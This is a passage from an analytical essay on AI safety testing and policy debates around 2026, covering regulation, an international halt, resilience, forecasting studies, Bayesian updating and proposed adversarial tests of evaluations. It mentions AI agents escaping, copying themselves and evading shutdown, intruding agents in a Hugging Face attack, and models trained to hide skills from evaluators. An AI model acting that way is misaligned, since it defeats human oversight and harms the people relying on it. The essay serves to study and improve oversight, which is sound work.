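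The Commission has been able to enforce these rules against developers only since August 2026. The law is good evidence that a large government can grant a regulator such powers, but four months is too little time to judge whether the Commission will use them against a leading American company. Even its strongest sanction, removal from the European market, wouldn't stop a developer in California from training or using a model internally.

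An international halt is harder, because each government needs to know that the other has stopped. If the halt limits how capable models can be, inspectors would need access to unreleased models, and METR has struggled to get such access from companies in its own country. Checking chips and large data centers would be easier, and a promise between governments to warn each other about escaped agents would require no capability test.

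The US and China have started modestly, agreeing to hold a dialogue on AI after President Xi's visit to Washington in September. The US also announced a channel for discussing incidents. Representative Ro Khanna had asked for more, including basic inspections, while Trump had attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI days earlier, according to Roll Call. The dialogue shows that the two rivals can talk about AI risks, but a treaty that stops either of them from training a better model is still a long way off.

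Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause unless there is an international agreement. Anyone who thinks China would never agree can use that condition to reject a pause forever while appearing to support one.

### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put much of the effort outside AI companies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people will have time to adapt. Since nobody can reliably estimate the odds of catastrophe, they favour measures that help across many possible futures. They object to making safety depend on controlling the model, but not to studying what models can do, and Kapoor himself led the App Store experiment.

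Phishing is Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketer or a thief will send it, so a rule for refusing such requests would either block honest customers or let thieves through. The email provider can see the sender, the link and the thousands of identical messages. Spending on email defences protects people whichever model the thief used, even if its weights are public. Narayanan and Kapoor also want better incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if the restrictions failed.

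Resilience doesn't depend on a capability threshold, though tests could help defenders decide what to fix first. It is also politically easy, since no company has to delay a product. Cantwell's framework includes help for state and local governments to protect essential services. Hugging Face showed that good defences can detect intruding agents, though it detected them only after they had got in.

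The argument for resilience depends mainly on the assumption that AI abilities take decades to spread, which would give defenders time to learn from small disasters. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled casts some doubt on that assumption, although Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that faster progress inside a laboratory doesn't mean faster adoption outside it. They would have more trouble with a pathogen that one group needs to release only once. Even people who fear that outcome should want better vaccines and hospitals, so resilience is worth funding alongside almost any other policy. But only people who already doubt that a sudden catastrophe is likely would accept it as a replacement for testing.

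### Judgments that have aged badly

In 2023, many people assumed that no serious company or politician would ask for a slowdown, and Amodei called a pause extreme. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he asked the whole industry to slow down, and CNA reported his fear that a group of agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. This reversal is limited, because the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was admitting embedded evaluators, and the rest of his plan depends on other companies and governments.

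The belief that the federal government would never switch off a leading American model lasted until June 2026. Expectations that it would override state AI laws have also been largely wrong so far. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on such laws, and every major attempt to override them since then has relied on something weaker than a statute.

Other pessimistic judgments still stand. Holly Elmore's claim that no scientific result would make campaigning unnecessary has held up, even after the Hugging Face attack, which was more frightening than a test result. The attack led to bills within days, but Congress had passed none of them by election day. A new bipartisan caucus on AI safety is a start, but its membership of more than two dozen representatives is well short of a House majority. No government has stopped its own developers from training more capable models.

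Audits, incident reporting, liability for hacking and chip limits aimed at China have the best prospects in Washington because each has support in both parties. A ban or a long domestic pause probably has to wait for a president who wants one, so January 2029 at the earliest unless Trump changes his mind. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double about six times by then, a 64-fold increase.

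## What evidence would move each side

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute organised an eight-week exercise in which 22 people who disagreed about AI looked for future events that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with excellent records at short-term prediction. The other eleven were worried about AI, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of them. The groups argued online and on video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. Most did this well, but few changed their minds. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median worried participant's estimate fell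 from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the political response to AI that spring.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions about the years to 2030, and the participants made forecasts on the best few dozen. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers worked out the chance of catastrophe if it didn't happen. They could then calculate how far apart two people would be, on average, once they knew the answer:

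expected gap = *p* × (gap if the event happens) + (1 − *p*) × (gap if it doesn't)

The question that did most to close the gap was about evaluators. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". These are the forecasts of the median pair, under the study's pseudonyms:

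| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, worried | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, before knowing | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The study combined the two estimates in the first row into a *p* of about 22%, which makes the expected gap just under 22 points, about one point less than before. On the study's own logarithmic measure, the question closed 5.35% of the gap. It was still the strongest question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, counting a quick and a detailed version, while the next best question was strongest for only seven.

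An alarming finding would push Blake and Yael further apart, because her estimate would rise much more than his. They would move closer only if the years passed and evaluators found nothing alarming. The median sceptic would have raised his estimate tenfold, to 1%, after an alarming finding, but he thought there was only a 1% chance of one.

Another question was whether the US government would require testing before release. The median person in each group said the answer would not change their estimate of the risk. Participants spent only about ten minutes on the question, so this is weak evidence. But it fits the rest of the study, in which people expected to learn much more from evaluators' findings than from a testing requirement.

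The institute has since scored some questions from the larger 2022 tournament that led to this study. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%, to the progress that AI then made on four benchmarks. This seems to support the worried side, but across all 38 questions with known answers, the most accurate forecasters did not differ systematically from the others in their views about long-term risk.

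The question about METR stays open until 2030. The small rogue deployment that METR thought plausible in early 2026 falls short of evading shutdown. The wording may also cause disputes, because the judges might accept an agent that rents servers from several companies and restarts any copy that goes down, or they might require it to break into a secured data centre.

### Observations that would count

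Rosenberg and colleagues asked how large the risk is. Someone who agrees with Yael about that could still want either more testing or a complete halt, so settling the disputes about testing requires separate observations.

| Dispute | Should move a defender of testing | Should move a critic | Made by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far abilities jump | A model shows a severe ability soon after a clean test | Dangerous skills stay within published forecasts for several generations of models | Neither, though two models exceeded UK AISI's hacking trends in May |
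| When danger begins | A model that nobody planned to release does serious harm | Evaluators spot a problem during training and the developer fixes it before any harm | The defender's, in the Hugging Face attack |
| Whether measurement can mature | In a blind contest, outsiders get far more out of a model than its developer did | Evaluators catch most models that someone has trained to hide a skill | No blind contest yet; in a UK AISI exercise in December 2025, methods without access to a model's internals mostly failed |
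| Whether to trust developers | Court documents show that a developer hid a dangerous result | An outside evaluator calls a profitable model too dangerous to release, and keeps its access | Neither; METR has kept its access after milder criticism |
| Whether results bind | A developer crosses its own threshold and carries on without the promised safeguards | An embedded evaluator's adverse finding stops a training run | Neither clearly; Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests |
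| Whether testing displaces rules | Legislators drop a strict bill and cite clean tests as the reason | A legislature passes a strict rule because of what evaluators found | Neither clearly |
| What is politically possible | A legislature passes a halt | The next Congress, with its Democratic majorities, also lets the strict bills die | Neither; that Congress meets in January |

The one clear entry did draw a concession from a defender, Apollo Research.

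Most of the empty entries are weak evidence so far. Suppose embedded evaluators would stop a training run about once a year if the arrangement works. Anthropic announced METR's terms in mid-October, so only about six weeks had passed by the start of December. Even if the arrangement works, there was an 89% chance that the evaluators would stop nothing in that time. Someone who was 50% confident that it works should now be 47% confident. After two years without a stopped run, that should fall to about 12%.

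That calculation assumes that at least one run was dangerous. If every run was safe, a working arrangement would also have stopped none of them. If embedded evaluators examined a run and let it proceed, and it later proved dangerous, that would be much stronger evidence against the arrangement than any number of months without a stopped run.

### One event, two updates

Take a regulator who is 30% confident that results bind, meaning that a bad test result can make a developer give up a valuable product. She learns that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. She thinks this was 50% likely if results bind and 20% likely if they don't. By Bayes' rule, her new confidence is:

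0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.15 / 0.29 = 52%

Her colleague also starts at 30%. But he thinks OpenAI was under so much legal and public pressure that it had a 40% chance of shelving the model even if results don't bind:

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.15 / 0.43 = 35%

She now thinks evaluation results probably constrain developers, while he has hardly changed his mind. They agree about what happened and disagree only about what OpenAI would have done anyway. More reports of the decision won't help them, but evidence about the reasons for it could. California's lawsuit could uncover a dated memo showing that staff recommended shelving the model before the pressure built up. It would also help if OpenAI kept withholding the model after public attention had faded.

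More cases would also help, but it would take about four like this one to move the colleague as far as one moves the regulator. The cases would have to be independent, because four companies that all shelved models during the same scandal would count for little more than one.

The inputs are guesses. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that a single probability can mislead because uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance. In its example, one side of a die certainly has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. An outsider who can't choose between the regulator's 20% and her colleague's 40% should likewise report a range of confidence, from 35% to 52%.

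People also update by different amounts because some of them already expected the news. According to Zvi, many people shifted towards expecting faster progress when METR reported in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. He changed his own expectations only slightly because he had already expected something like it.

### Why evidence may move nobody

Leicht's complaint that each side sees what it expects in the same result applied again on 20 November, when METR updated its measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the rest of the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse at tasks that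 need judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Someone who fears that AI will soon automate research can cite the exponential growth, and someone who doubts it can cite the useless evaluations.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. This need not contradict METR, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark. Better access to evidence doesn't always remove the ambiguity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", even for people who had seen it.

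People can draw different conclusions from the same alarming result. One worried participant in the 2023 study said she would be a bit less worried if evaluators discovered dangerous autonomy by 2030, because it would mean evaluations worked. Another thought the same discovery would mean less time was left.

Some critics and defenders hold positions that no test result could count against. Suppose a critic is 60% confident that a model is dangerous, and an alarming test result would raise that to 80%. A clean result then has to lower it below 60%. If he instead goes up to 70%, saying that a clean result only proves the model is hiding something, he is making a mistake, because he should have been above 70% before the test. If he thinks the test is poor, he can reasonably lower his estimate only slightly after a clean result. Defenders make the same kind of mistake when they say that catching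 a danger shows testing works and missing one shows testing needs more money.

Extreme confidence has almost the same effect. One sceptic in the study initially put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Evidence a thousand times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't would have raised that estimate only to one in a million.

Who reports the evidence also matters. The participants' most informative questions for the years to 2030 were about whether people they respected would change their minds. The study asked sceptics to imagine that at least three of five named AI safety researchers had halved their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they would not change their own estimates. A finding by METR may be just as unpersuasive to someone who sees METR as part of the other side.

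Finally, no measurement can settle how much risk is acceptable. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast, concludes that people differ mostly over causes and forecasts, and less over morals. Evidence could help resolve those differences over causes and forecasts, but a debate about how large the risk is may never reach the question of what to give up to reduce it. Two people could agree that a two-year halt would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% and delay many new medicines, and still disagree about whether to support it.

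Values can also lead people to agree even when their forecasts differ. One sceptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die.

### Results that people act on

Some evaluations may fail to persuade because of how people design them. Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, worried that many proposals rested on little more than the feeling that something must be done. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, judges an evaluation by four criteria and often saw proposals that met none of them:

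- Testers can measure the ability rigorously, with a test so simple that onlookers can see nobody rigged it.
- The test gives information over a wide range of ability, and not only when a model is close to a pass mark.
- The ability is clearly worrying, as hacking and deception are.
- The result would lead somebody to do something useful.

METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol lacked rigour, because the choice of scoring rule changed the result more than twentyfold. Ngo similarly objects that numerical forecasts of AI risk often launder "vibes into credible-sounding headline numbers". The regulator's 52% would deserve the same criticism if she presented it as a finding.

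Ngo expected model releases, demonstrations and "warning shots" to prompt much more action than evaluations would. He has mostly been right so far, since OpenAI's training pauses and several bills in Congress followed incidents.

He was less convincing about automated AI research, which he thought would worry only people who already believed in the danger. A reader called Daniel_Eth replied that most people who dismiss the danger do so because it sounds like science fiction, and that it would sound less like science fiction if AI were visibly doing AI research.

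METR's report on Anthropic partly tested this disagreement. Newsroom America says it "sparked fears of full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. This supports Daniel_Eth's view only if some of the people it alarmed had previously dismissed the risk, and nobody seems to have checked. The report evidently didn't scare off investors. Anthropic was still preparing its stock market debut when METR published, and two weeks later MIT Technology Review called the debut a blockbuster. But investors may welcome news that a company's products are improving twice as fast. A better test would be to ask the same few hundred people about AI risk before and after the next such report.

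### Tests that both sides could accept in advance

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a study together and state beforehand what each result would mean. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) used this method to test three rival hypotheses about political ideology and stubborn beliefs, in two studies with 6,181 participants. The scientists in these projects don't usually switch sides. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that somebody had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Still, a result is harder to explain away once both sides have agreed in writing what it would mean.

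A blind elicitation contest could test how much of a model's capability developers' own tests miss. The developer would give a referee its best setup for a model in a sealed file, and an outside team would build its own setup with the same model, budget and time. The referee would run both on ten dangerous-capability tasks that neither team had seen. If the outsiders were no better than the developer, they would have only about a 1% chance of winning nine or more tasks. The two sides would also need to agree on how large a gap would change their views. If outsiders typically doubled the developer's score, defenders would accept much wider safety buffers. If they typically added less than a tenth, critics would stop assuming that developers' tests miss most of what a model can do. UK AISI could referee, with METR or SecureBio as the outside team.

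**Ceilings on the next models.** For each of twenty dangerous skills, forecasters would set a ceiling, a score they were 90% sure the next generation of models would not exceed. If they were well calibrated and the skills were independent, models would exceed about two ceilings on average, and five or more only 4% of the time. In practice skills improve together, so one strong model might exceed several ceilings at once, which would itself be evidence for the people who expect jumps. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes AI Digest's yearly survey, which Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project helped to analyse. These groups could add questions on hacking and laboratory skills, and UK AISI could do the scoring.

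Sealed release plans could show whether test results change releases. Before dangerous-capability tests began, a developer would give an auditor its intended launch date, safeguards and customers. After the launch, the auditor would publish what had changed and the developer's stated reasons. A company could cheat by filing an implausibly reckless plan and then appearing to improve it. The auditor could catch some of this by comparing the plan with what the company had told its sales staff and cloud suppliers. The first few plans would prove little, but a dozen releases by several companies would give critics and defenders a much better record than they have now.

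**Comparing shallow and deep access.** For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through Anthropic's ordinary API to assess whether AI was dramatically accelerating the company's research. In an eleven-week study of Anthropic's pace, METR examined much the same question with far more access. Evaluators could set up such comparisons deliberately, using separate teams that didn't share notes. Developers would have a good case for limiting access if the short reviews usually reached the same conclusions as the long ones, while governments would have good reason to require more if the short reviews usually missed something important.

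The political dispute needs political scientists, who could run the experiment on legislative aides. METR and ControlAI could jointly write the passage about safety tests that half of the aides would read. The University of Pennsylvania's Adversarial Collaboration Project, which helped fund the study of stubborn beliefs, would be an obvious organiser.

All of these tests depend on people continuing to take part. METR used a randomised trial to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, but now calls that method unreliable. Some developers declined to join the follow-up study or kept some of their work out of it, so the raw data probably understated the speedup. Critics and defenders should therefore agree beforehand on what happens if a test breaks down. For example, if an AI developer withdrew from the elicitation contest after seeing the tasks, the referee could record a win for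 the outsiders.
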